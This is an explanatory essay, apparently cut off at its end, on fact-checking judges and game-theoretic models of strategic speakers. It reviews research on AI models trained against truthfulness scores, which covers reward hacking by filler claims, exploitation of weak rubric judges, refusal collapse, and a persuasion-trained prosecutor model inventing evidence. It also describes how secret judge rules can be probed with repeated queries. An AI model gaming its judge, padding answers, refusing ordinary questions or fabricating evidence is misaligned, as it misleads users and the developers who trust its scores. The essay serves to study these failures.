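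A vague statement may therefore be the most that a biased speaker can credibly say. In this model, pressing the mayor for exact figures would not help voters, who would have no reason to believe the figures. A judge could make exact figures believable, which may do more good than catching lies.

### What a lie detector changes

Several models add a lie detector to this kind of game, and *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking* (Levkun, 2022) describes two of them. Balbuzanov's *Lies and consequences* (2019) starts from Crawford and Sobel's model and lets the listener detect a false message with some fixed probability. The speaker may then reveal everything, even if the detector rarely works, because the listener can respond to a detected lie in a way the speaker dislikes. In Dziuda and Salas's (2018) model, the speaker and listener have no interests in common, and better detection always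 gives the listener more information.

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, reach a less encouraging result when the speaker can commit in advance to a policy that listeners know. The policy need not be honest. It might be to praise every good plan and half of the bad ones, as long as the speaker keeps to it. A politician with a long and well-known record may come close to this.

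Suppose the mayor will propose 300 plans, and 100 of them are good. Voters can't tell which, and they back a plan only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The mayor wants them to back every plan. For each one, the mayor says either "this plan is good" or "this plan is bad", and a judge then flags some fraction of the false statements and none of the true ones.

With no judge, the mayor's best policy is to praise all 100 good plans and 100 of the 200 bad ones. Half of the 200 praised plans are then good, which is just enough for voters to back them all. Voters decide correctly on 200 of the 300 plans, by backing the 100 good ones and rejecting 100 bad ones. They would have done equally well by ignoring the mayor and rejecting every plan.

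Now suppose the judge flags 20 percent of false statements. If the mayor's policy stayed the same, voters would see 20 of the 100 lies flagged, and they would be better off. But a praised plan without a flag would now be more than 50 percent likely to be good. The mayor can therefore lie more, and does so until that chance falls back to 50 percent.

| Share of lies that the judge flags | Bad plans that the mayor praises | Lies with a flag | Lies without a flag | Correct decisions by voters |
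|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 of 300 |
| 20% | 125 | 25 | 100 | 200 of 300 |
| 40% | 167 | 67 | 100 | 200 of 300 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 of 300 |
| 80% | 188 | 150 | 38 | 250 of 300 |

At 50 percent the mayor already praises every bad plan and has no lies left to add, so voters start to benefit from any further improvement. If μ is the share of good plans and t is how confident voters must be before they back one, the judge is useless to them until its detection rate passes

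1 − μ(1 − t) / (t(1 − μ)).

If only a tenth of the plans were good, a judge would have to catch 89 percent of lies before voters gained anything.

In the last row of the table, the mayor sometimes calls a good plan bad, because a flag on that lie would prove that the plan is good. This tactic seems unlikely in real politics. Without it, voters would decide correctly on 260 plans.

Better detection can even leave listeners worse off. Min and Ederer also consider speakers who keep to their announced policy only some of the time. If the mayor keeps to it a third of the time, voters decide correctly on nearly 225 plans when the judge catches just under 25 percent of lies, but on only 200 when it catches slightly more. Below that point, voters don't trust the mayor enough to act on unflagged praise. Once the judge catches more lies, they find unflagged praise just believable enough to act on,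 and the mayor uses this to win support for bad plans.

### Do better detectors lead people to lie more?

The evidence so far suggests that fact-checking doesn't make speakers lie more often. Samad and Rentschler, in *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, ran a laboratory version of this kind of game and found that people lied no more often when a device flagged some of their false messages. They think an aversion to lying may explain this. The Italian politicians also made fewer incorrect statements after being fact-checked, although that study looked at a single public correction, not a more accurate detector.

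The model probably goes wrong by assuming that speakers don't mind getting caught. In the model, a flag reveals that one plan is bad and has no other consequence. Marginal Revolution's *Fact Checking Increases Fake News* (2022) points out that voters in the model cannot punish politicians for lying, and that detection could do more good if voters were able to.

Listeners can punish only the lies they discover. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an AI model discussed four science and logic questions with each participant, then argued for the wrong answer to a fifth. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. Among them, the model persuaded 67 percent of those it had earlier advised correctly, but only 21 percent of those it had advised incorrectly. Among participants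 who never saw the answers, it persuaded 38 percent after correct advice and 48 percent after incorrect advice, a difference small enough to be chance. A public verdict could supply the missing feedback if people see it and remember who made the claim.

The effect also depends on which errors the detector makes. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, study detectors that sometimes raise false alarms. They prove that a detector tuned mainly to catch lies encourages more honesty than one tuned mainly to avoid false alarms. Listeners do best when the rates of missed lies and false alarms are equal. In some cases, a deceptive speaker benefits from a more accurate detector.

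### Vague language and silence

The mayor in Min and Ederer's basic model must call each plan good or bad. Suppose we add a third option, "Norvale takes safety seriously", which no judge can refute. The mayor can say this about all 100 good plans and 100 of the 200 bad ones, and admit that the rest are bad. Voters who hear the vague sentence know that the plan has a 50 percent chance of being good, so they back it. They again decide correctly on only 200 plans, and a judge that caught every lie would not help them, because the mayor hasn't told any.

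In a closely related result, Min and Ederer prove that lie detection, however accurate, has no effect on how well either side does when the range of possible facts or messages is larger than in their basic model. A speaker who can commit to a strategy in advance gains more from being able to avoid the detector than from the chance that it will miss a lie.

Lukyanov and Safaryan, in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, rule out lies about anything checkable and let members of the audience decide whether to check. When checking becomes easier for the audience, the speaker's best response is to provide less information. The speaker could not tell checkable lies to begin with, so this predicted retreat is not a switch away from them.

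A statement can be hard to check without sounding vague. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that checking some hard-to-verify false articles cost an AI agent 3 to 169 times as much as it cost AI models to write them.

The value of silence depends on what listeners would do without any information. Levkun models a speaker who can claim that a proposal is good, claim that it is bad, or say nothing, but who can't commit in advance to a rule for choosing among these. A fact-checker decides how often to check each claim, and some checks are inconclusive.

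If voters would reject the proposal without further evidence, the speaker gains nothing by staying silent. A little-known challenger in an election may be in this position. A speaker with a good proposal makes whichever claim the fact-checker is most likely to check, since only a successful check will convince voters. More checking helps both voters and honest speakers.

A popular incumbent is more likely to face voters who would accept the proposal anyway. Speakers can then stay silent whether their proposals are good or bad, and voters will still accept. Suppose that two thirds of proposals are good and voters accept anything with at least a 50 percent chance of being good. If every speaker stays silent, voters accept every proposal and are wrong a third of the time, even if the fact-checker is ready to check every claim. Another possible outcome is that speakers with good proposals make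 checkable claims, which makes silence look suspicious, but nothing in the model guarantees this.

When a judge finds "nothing to check", it protects listeners only if they treat the lack of a claim as a bad sign. Some scoring systems try to build this in by penalizing speakers for vagueness.

Levkun also finds that a fact-checker that favours the speaker never checks anything if the audience would accept the proposal anyway. Adding a second fact-checker can reduce checking, because each hopes the other will do it. Lower checking costs can only support more informative communication in this model, which appears to contradict Lukyanov and Safaryan. But Levkun's fact-checker sets its policy before the speaker chooses a claim, whereas in Lukyanov and Safaryan's model the speaker commits to a policy first, anticipating which members of the audience will check. A campaign that plans its messages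 around cheap public chatbots seems closer to the second model.

### How true statements mislead

Unlike vague speakers, speakers who mislead with true statements can be fully specific. They can mislead by leaving facts out, presenting facts in a suggestive order, or relying on what an answer implies.

We can calculate how much omission misleads voters in a simple case. Suppose the city of Norvale publishes figures for 12 kinds of crime, and voters think the city is equally likely to be getting safer or more dangerous. Each figure has a 75 percent chance of having fallen if the city is getting safer, and a 25 percent chance if it is getting more dangerous. The mayor truthfully announces that burglary, car theft and vandalism are down.

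If the mayor had picked those three crimes at random, the news would be strong evidence. Three falls out of three would be 27 times as likely in a city that is getting safer as in one that is getting more dangerous, and voters should be 96 percent confident that Norvale is getting safer. But a mayor who looks at all 12 figures first can announce three that fell whenever at least three did. This is almost certain in a city that is getting safer, and it also happens 61 percent of the time in one that is getting more dangerous. Voters who know that the mayor chose the figures this way should be only 62 percent confident.

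A judge that rates claims one at a time rates all three claims as supported in both cases. It will probably also miss the other nine figures, because a search for falling car theft returns evidence about car theft.

The order of two true statements can suggest that one caused the other. If a mayor says "We put 500 more officers on the street. Violent crime fell by 12 percent," hearers may credit the officers. They are less likely to do so if the mayor reverses the two sentences. The judge splits both versions into the same two claims and marks both claims as supported, so its verdict can't reflect the difference.

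What a statement implies often depends on the conversation. If a reporter asks whether violent crime has fallen by 40 percent and the mayor replies, "This July had 40 percent fewer robberies than July 2021," many listeners will take that as a yes. A judge that receives only the reply cannot detect that implication. Min and Ederer define a lie by the literal meaning of a message partly because, they argue, fact-checking works this way in practice.

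Human fact-checkers sometimes look beyond a claim's literal meaning, however. PolitiFact's "half true" rating covers claims that are partly accurate but leave out "important details" or take things out of context. Its "mostly false" rating includes claims that contain some truth but ignore facts that would give a different impression. Nyhan and Reifler counted both ratings as negative, and Mattozzi and colleagues counted "half-false" statements as incorrect. Neither study therefore shows whether politicians replaced outright falsehoods with misleading truths or cut back on both.

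An automated judge could follow PolitiFact and rate the impression a statement gives. It would need to work out what hearers are likely to conclude, search for evidence about that conclusion, and decide which missing facts matter. Each step leaves more room for disagreement than checking a number does. Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. When two members of Jones's team independently labelled a sample of persuasive conversations, their kappa was only 0.36 for misleading statements, compared with 0.48 to 0.86 for the other categories. If people can't agree on which statements mislead, developers will struggle to train a judge to find them or to measure how often it succeeds.

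### Persuaders who were free to lie

Not every speaker with a motive to deceive prefers misleading truths. Jones and colleagues analyzed 3,563 conversations from their four experiments, in which AI models or people argued for an assigned answer to a question about science, logic or probability. They used a language model to label the tactics in each conversation. The model identified misleading statements in 37 percent of the conversations with AI persuaders and 25 percent of those with human persuaders. It identified false statements in 51 and 49 percent, respectively. Only 51 conversations, or 1.4 percent, contained a misleading statement and no false one.

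The result holds even if we exclude persuaders defending the right answer. AI models that had to defend a wrong answer made a false statement in 94 percent of conversations, so they could have misled with only true statements in at most 6 percent.

Nobody was checking these persuaders, though, and the AI models' instructions explicitly allowed them to give false information. The persuaders had no reason to look for a misleading truth when they could simply lie. Each question also had one correct and one incorrect answer. It is hard to defend the wrong answer to a physics question without saying something false, because there are far fewer true facts to choose from than when a mayor defends a crime record.

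In the same data, misleading statements were associated with about 50% higher odds of persuading the listener, even after the researchers controlled for other tactics such as flattery. The link may not be causal, since flattery was the only tactic that predicted success when they looked only at the persuader's first message. Still, the results give some reason to worry that persuaders who had to give up false statements under a judge would use misleading ones instead.

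Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether AI models become vague when they have a motive to mislead. They put eight language models in the mayor's position in the cheap-talk game. Each model saw its own bias and a number between 0 and 1, then sent a message to a listener. In the main tests, the instructions stressed honesty, the model's own payoff, or neither.

The models hardly ever used vague ranges. They typically reported the true number plus their bias, so a model with a bias of 0.12 would report 0.62 when given 0.50. The listener was a statistical procedure that had learned from other messages how each model's reports related to the truth, so it could subtract the bias. At a bias of 0.12, the messages carried 82 percent of the information about the true number, measured in 20 steps, compared with 18 percent in the most informative equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model. (These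 averages exclude Llama 3.3, which too often failed to follow the required format.) Telling models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

Some models could be strategically vague. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory predicts, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and its bias, while the other four almost never did.

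But vagueness would not have helped the models in this experiment. Their payoff depended on the squared distance between the listener's estimate and the estimate they wanted. With a bias of 0.12, a model loses 0.12², or 0.014, if the listener fully corrects for its exaggeration. If it says only "modest" or "strong", its average loss rises to 0.050, because the listener's estimate is often far off in either direction. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore don't claim to know what the models would do where vagueness is advantageous.

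A judge could create that situation. It would mark 0.62 as false when the true number is 0.50, even though a listener who knows the bias can recover 0.50 from it. It would accept "strong", which is true but could mean anything from 0.26 to 1. An adviser that wanted good verdicts would therefore say "strong" instead of 0.62, and the listener who knows the bias would lose most of the information the adviser used to reveal. A listener who didn't know about the bias would have believed 0.62, and might be better off with the vaguer answer.

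## What AI models learn when trained on a truthfulness score

The language models in the cheap-talk experiment were not rewarded for a good verdict. Developers can use the verdict as a training reward, which makes the model a strategic speaker with thousands of attempts and feedback on each one.

Reinforcement learning on a truthfulness score usually works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to one question.
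2. The judge scores each answer.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for that question. It then adjusts the model so that answers like the above-average ones become more likely and answers like the below-average ones less likely.
4. The program moves on to the next question and repeats the process.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used about 4,000 questions and scored four answers to each, about 16,000 in all. They first had to cut their judge's time per answer from two minutes to less than five seconds. By comparison, a speaker in the rewording experiments had at most 15 versions of a claim to choose from. Training also changes how a model answers questions it has never seen, whereas a campaign that finds a passing wording gets only one claim past the judge.

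Training favours whatever raises the score, though developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A model can raise its score by leaving out a claim it would probably have got wrong, which is what the developers want, or by adding many facts that nobody asked for.

### Why padding pays

The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* starts from S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that the judge finds evidence for. The added 1 prevents a division by zero when an answer contains no claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the 1 also gives a long answer a higher score than a short one of the same accuracy.

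| Answer | Supported claims (S) | All claims (T) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain fact | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Five claims, 80 percent supported | 4 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Fifty claims, 80 percent supported | 40 | 50 | 0.78 |
| Five claims, 80 percent supported, plus ten easy facts | 14 | 15 | 0.88 |

The bonus for length alone shrinks quickly, since ten claims with 80 percent supported already earn a reward of 0.73. Adding easy facts raises the reward more because it also raises the share of claims that the judge supports. One more claim raises the expected reward whenever its chance of passing is higher than the current reward. An answer with a reward of 0.67 therefore gains from any claim that is more than 67 percent likely to pass, even if the claim is irrelevant to the question. True but irrelevant statements are called filler claims.

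In an early run, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers tried adding two bonuses to the reward, one for the number of supported claims and one for relevance. The model earned the relevance bonus when a second language model preferred its answer to the original model's. The table shows average results on six sets of questions. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, made the final comparisons with the original model's answers.

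| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| S/(1 + T) | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| S/(1 + T) and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| S/(1 + T) and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with ten times the detail bonus | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

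The reward for accuracy and detail looks best in the first two columns of results, but it produced the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that those answers contained correct but general statements that were less relevant to the question.

### Five methods, trained again

Amatya and colleagues retrained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each of five published methods for making models more factual. They tested the resulting models on biographies, other requests for factual information and two sets of short questions. No method significantly improved on the original model, except for one small gain and one anomalous result caused by one-word answers.

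The small gain came from FactGRPO, their name for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. After a language model had removed irrelevant claims, FactGRPO scored 0.017 higher than the untrained model on biographies, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines an answer's accuracy and level of detail. Filler claims appeared in 36 percent of its biographies, and its training reward rose with the number of filler claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote answers of normal length.

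The study doesn't show that training on the reward taught the model to pad. Removing the filler lowered the untrained model's score by 7 points on biographies and 13 on the other requests, and FactGRPO's by 4 and 15. The 36 percent is also the lowest figure among the trained methods that answered at length, and the highest is about 46 percent. Language models evidently pad even without this training, and padding raises their usual scores. The true losses are probably smaller, because when two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with only 55 percent of the decisions to remove a claim as irrelevant.

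Several of the reproductions were partial, which matters a lot for how to read the main result:

- FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about 11 percent of the published training, and the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They say themselves that this run tests a tenth of the training budget and not the method.
- For FAITH, the reinforcement learning covered about a fifth of one pass through the data. A final stage that corrects answers using retrieved documents was missing, because the material for it was unavailable at the time.
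- For FactAlign, they retrained a smaller model and left out part of the training data, and it got worse. The model that the original developers released did improve on its starting point, with 19 percent fewer unsupported claims and 6 percent more supported ones.
- FLAME got a full-size run with 70 billion parameters, but with substitutes for reward models that its developers never released. The gain in accuracy held up. The claim that it cost nothing in helpfulness did not, since people's stand-in, a GPT-4 judge, preferred its answers to those of ordinary training only 37.7 percent of the time, compared with a published 51.2 percent.

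The fifth method, KnowRL, came closest to its published behaviour, and that behaviour turned out to be a problem in itself.

### Refusals and three-word biographies

KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and gives 1 for declining to answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is 3p − 1, so it should answer only if p is above two thirds. A small model rarely has that high a chance of being right on hard questions.

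In four of the retraining runs, the model ended up refusing 97 to 100 percent of the questions. These runs either used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper, or skipped a preparatory stage in which the model imitates good answers. With the preparatory stage and the paper's learning rate, refusals stayed near 0.2 percent. So the reward favored refusing, but whether the model learned to refuse nearly every question depended on how it was trained.

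The version that KnowRL's developers released had moved a long way in that direction. On 500 short factual questions, its accuracy rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent, counting only the questions it answered. But its refusals rose from 10 to 93 percent, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Wrong answers also fell, from about 440 to 33, so many users might still prefer the trained model. But it had not learned more facts, although a reader of the accuracy figure would naturally assume it had.

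FAITH produced the one-word answers, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. These short answers gave it the highest share of supported claims on biographies, 37 percent compared with 35 percent for the untrained model. The collapse happened while the model was imitating short quiz answers, before reinforcement learning began, so the reward was not the main cause. But the reward then gave the model no incentive to write more.

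### Training that did improve accuracy

The full training method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues raised the share of supported claims by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims by 23 percent. They used one version of the judge for training and another for the final test, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned the first version's quirks. But both versions work in much the same way, and no people checked the answers.

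In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward. An answer earns 1 if the judge finds nothing in it that contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Filler claims can't raise this reward, and each one adds a risk that the judge will find a contradiction. If every claim had an independent 95 percent chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims would earn the reward about 60 percent of the time, and one with 20 claims about 36 percent of the time.

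This worked well on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. The share of wrong claims in its long answers fell from 61.9 to 37.5 percent. Its biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were wrong.

For comparison, the same team trained the model with a reward equal to the percentage of claims that the judge supported. Errors fell almost as far, to 40.6 percent, but the model's score on a test of general answer quality dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, the score fell only to 53.9. A third reward, a language model's grade for overall quality, raised the error rate slightly, to 65.4 percent.

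The all-or-nothing reward favors brevity, which is the opposite weakness to that of S/(1 + T). When the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, the answers became too short to be useful. The reward also doesn't discourage vagueness, because a claim too vague for any document to contradict earns full marks. The steady number of correct claims suggests that the answers didn't become much vaguer in these runs.

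In *Only Say What You Know*, an outside team, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), later trained four models with each kind of reward and scored them on a combination of accuracy and detail. On Qwen models with four and eight billion parameters, the average score changed by less than a point. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 1 to 2 points, and Llama-3.1-8B gained about 6.5. The Llama result is hard to reconcile with what Amatya and colleagues found on the same model, though their much shorter training probably explains part of the difference.

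Luo and colleagues got larger gains, of 2.6 to 10.3 points, without using the score as a reward. They had a judge mark each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, had GPT-5 rewrite the answer using only the reliable steps, and trained the model to imitate the result. This optimizes less strongly against the judge than reinforcement learning does, but the same scoring method was used for both the labels and the final test, so the gains may be overstated.

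### When more training makes things worse

Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if the model became more than 10 percent worse on any test of general ability. The classic evidence for stopping early is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They treated one large reward model's ratings as the truth and used them to train smaller reward models. When they optimized language models against the smaller reward models, the scores from those models kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell.

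They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far a model's answers have moved from the original model's. When they simply picked the best of n answers, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and by d = 10 the whole gain has disappeared. They fitted the curve using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d, and the decline is slower. The true score also peaked higher when the reward model was larger or had learned from more data.

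Newer methods show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model to exploit. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton could not find a clean rule for how much more data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If K is the KL divergence that the developers allow and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, the best possible gain grows roughly as

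√min(log M, K).

The developers should therefore increase K in proportion to log M. A smaller K misses some of the attainable gain, and a larger one risks over-optimization. The rule very closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model served as the truth. It is rather discouraging, because going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 40 percent.

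A judge that looks up evidence may do better than this, because it gets new information about each claim instead of relying only on what it learned from labels. The limit applies more directly to judges that have learned what truthful answers tend to look like.

### Weak and strong judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a better judge helps. Each medical or scientific question came with a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and the reward was the weighted share of items the judge ticked. A panel of three stronger models checked the same answers but did not influence the training.

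The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9 percent of medical items and 75.8 percent of science items. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92.1 percent of the items in each field. With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. The reward and the panel's score stayed close together with the strong judge.

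To measure exploitation, the researchers took the items the judge had newly ticked since the last check, 25 training steps earlier, and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

| Judge | Medical: new ticks that the panel rejected | Science: new ticks that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

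By the end of the medical training, about two thirds of the items the model was newly getting credit for were missing from its answers. Before training, the weak judge had wrongly credited only about 10 percent of all medical items. The first figure is a share of newly credited items and the second a share of all items, but a developer who knew only the judge's ordinary error rate would still have badly underestimated the problem. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the main model, which had seven billion.

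Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, confirmed the damage. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They ticked rubric items that asked for two things when the answer contained only one, credited claims that the answer only hinted at, and accepted related ideas in place of the ones requested. A truth judge makes much the same error when it marks a whole sentence as supported after finding evidence for half of it.

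The strong judge solved only part of the problem. Three judges preferred the trained medical model to the original on 85.8 percent of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 2.91 lower on conciseness. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, and very little was on errors it should avoid. The model learned to write long, comprehensive answers that contained more false claims.

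### Why wrong approvals do the most damage

A panel of language models can also be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar V, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task in which a program can compute the truth. A set of rules decides whether an AI agent may take an action, based on ten features such as the tool it would use and the user's role. The model has to explain the decision by citing the features that determined it. Because the rules were fully known and there were 124,416 possible cases, the researchers could work out exactly which features mattered in each one.

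A four-billion-parameter model was trained with the exact judge and with seven faulty ones. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table has two scores for the same judge, they come from separate runs.

| Judge | What is wrong with it | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features are enough to settle the decision, but ignores superfluous ones | 0.667, 0.639 |
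| Recall only | Rewards relevant features, but ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only that the explanation gives the right decision | 0.714 |
| Noisy | Misreads each feature 5, 15 or 30 percent of the time | 0.821 at 5%; 0.678, 0.648 at 15%; 0.641 at 30% |
| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | Uses a language model to read which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |

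The sufficiency and recall-only judges both approve too much, and the model exploited both by citing features that didn't matter. With the sufficiency judge, it came to cite about eight of the ten features, in one example where only three mattered. In one run, that judge's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

Heavy noise did about as much harm in total, but the judge with 30 percent noise was also much less accurate. In a test before training, it preferred the worse of two explanations 31 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the sufficiency judge. Judges that err towards approval did 2.3 times as much damage as judges that err towards rejection, after adjusting for how often the judges ranked answers wrongly and how often their scores gave the model anything to learn from.

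Their explanation is that a wrong approval rewards a specific behavior, which the model can then learn. If the judge rewards citing everything, for example, the model can learn to cite everything. A wrong rejection mostly wastes a good answer without pushing the model toward any particular behavior.

Training compares answers to the same question, so their ranking matters more than the level of their scores. The outdated judge scored answers far too low but usually ranked them correctly, and it did no measurable harm. The outcome-only judge gave nearly every explanation full marks because nearly all of them gave the right decision, so the model learned nothing from 137 of 150 training steps.

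When the researchers repeated the work with different software and a second model, the pattern held up better than the numbers. Training on the sufficiency judge lowered the true score in all ten new runs, by 0.02 to 0.10 compared with training on the exact judge. The original loss was 0.22, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The ratio of 2.3 rose to 3.2, with an uncertainty range from 1.0 to 10.5. The one language-model judge that did no harm was tested in only one run, on a task much tidier than political speech.

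A flaw also has to be reliable before a model will learn to exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes training with a judge that approved wrong answers that triggered a particular rule, such as one based on the word "python". When the rule always applied, training collapsed. When it applied 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50 percent the model stopped exploiting the flaw and learned almost normally.

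### Models that are trained to persuade

In all these experiments, the score was the model's only goal. The mayor of Norvale also wants votes, and a company may want its sales model to close deals. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of conflict between goals using criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. The trained model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and a second model played a juror. The reward was how much the juror's belief in a conviction rose over three rounds.

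With a juror who started out sceptical, the average rise for a four-billion-parameter model grew from 0.49 to 0.86 after 100 training steps. The number of invented pieces of evidence went from about one per trial to more than six, although nobody had told the model to invent anything. Inventions also became more common when the researchers moved the trained model to other settings, where it sold houses or gave nutrition advice.

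The most direct remedy was to penalize misleading or coercive tactics. A language model checked for 11 of them, and each one it found lowered the prosecutor's score by 0.3. Since a juror who starts at 0.1 can move by at most 0.9, three tactics cancelled even a perfect result. The penalty reduced the number of tactics by 55 to 72 percent, with the largest reductions in models that had first been trained to imitate honest examples. It also made the prosecutors less persuasive. The rise in the juror's belief grew by 26 to 49 percent over training, compared with at least 75 percent when training rewarded only persuasion.

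Most of the improvement was a drop in coercion, such as pressing the juror to change their mind. False and distorted evidence was harder to remove, which is a problem if the penalty is mainly meant to make a model truthful.

Teaching the model to recognize its own fabrications made it almost perfect at spotting them when asked, but it still used about as many misleading and coercive tactics as before. Honest examples without a penalty helped at first, but the effect faded as the model continued to train on persuasion alone.

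These trials were easy to judge because the judge could compare every claim with a short list of evidence. The model that imposed the penalty also counted the tactics afterwards, so some that seemed to disappear may be ones it no longer detected.

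## Secret rules, random checks and stronger evidence

Designers who expect speakers to adapt can keep the judge's rule secret, make its verdicts partly random, have a better checker audit a sample of claims, or give the judge better evidence. Support for secrecy, randomness and audits comes mostly from proofs and simulations in which speakers respond exactly as the model assumes. Of the defences below, only fixed checks that can overrule a language model and judges briefed on persuasion tactics have been tested against an opponent that knew something about them.

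### Keeping the rule secret

Secrecy is most useful when a public rule would be easy to satisfy. In the worked example at a cost of 1d, every claim could reach any bar on the scale, so a public verdict carried no information. If speakers knew nothing about the rule and did not change their claims, a secret bar at 0.6 would sort them perfectly. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that a secret rule that ignores gaming can sometimes beat the best public one.

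Keeping the bar secret tends to backfire when designers also raise it. If climbing a distance d costs 5d, a bar at 0.8 works only because speakers with weaker true claims climb to it. If those speakers think the bar is at 0.78, they climb only that far and fail, and anyone already between 0.78 and 0.8 doesn't climb and fails too. A mistake of 0.02 therefore makes half of all true claims fail. Guessing too high does less harm. If speakers think the bar is at 0.82, only the one in twenty true claims that start below 0.62 fail, because their speakers decide the climb isn't worth it.

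Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error that secrecy causes the "price of opacity". They estimated it using 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, simulating applicants who inferred a secret rule from other people's results. When each applicant had only a few results to learn from, secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have passed a public rule failed the secret one. When each applicant had 4,096 results, the loss was still about 4 points.

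One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her real record, but the lender had refused nearly everyone whose results she could see, so she changed her record and lost the loan. If a judge refuted one of a volunteer campaign's true claims without explanation, the campaign could make the same mistake, for instance by removing the exact figure from its next claim.

Ghalme and colleagues also prove that secrecy reduces accuracy whenever the share of people whose outcome it changes exceeds twice the error rate of the best public rule, plus an allowance for what the designers have yet to learn. Secrecy is therefore most clearly a mistake where a public rule would have worked well.

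*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* considers a judge that its designers keep updating. Speakers can't see the current rule, so they respond to an average of past ones. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − m), where m is the weight that speakers give each rule relative to the next newer one. If m is 0.9, the factor is 10. In other cases, the factor depends on how many inputs speakers can make look the same, which is probably a large number for text. These results assume that some fixed rule would make no mistakes. If the designers already knew that rule and never changed it, secrecy would do no harm in this model, because speakers would be responding to the right rule.

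Repeated queries gradually reveal secret rules. A team that can test drafts could locate a single secret threshold to within 0.01 in seven queries by halving the range each time. Real judges have more complicated rules, but the team only needs one wording that passes. Honest speakers who post once without testing anything go longest without learning the rules, so secrecy may end up hiding the rules mainly from them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the standard, the evidence and the reasons for each verdict, and keep secret only details that speakers don't need in order to be accurate.

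### Making verdicts partly random

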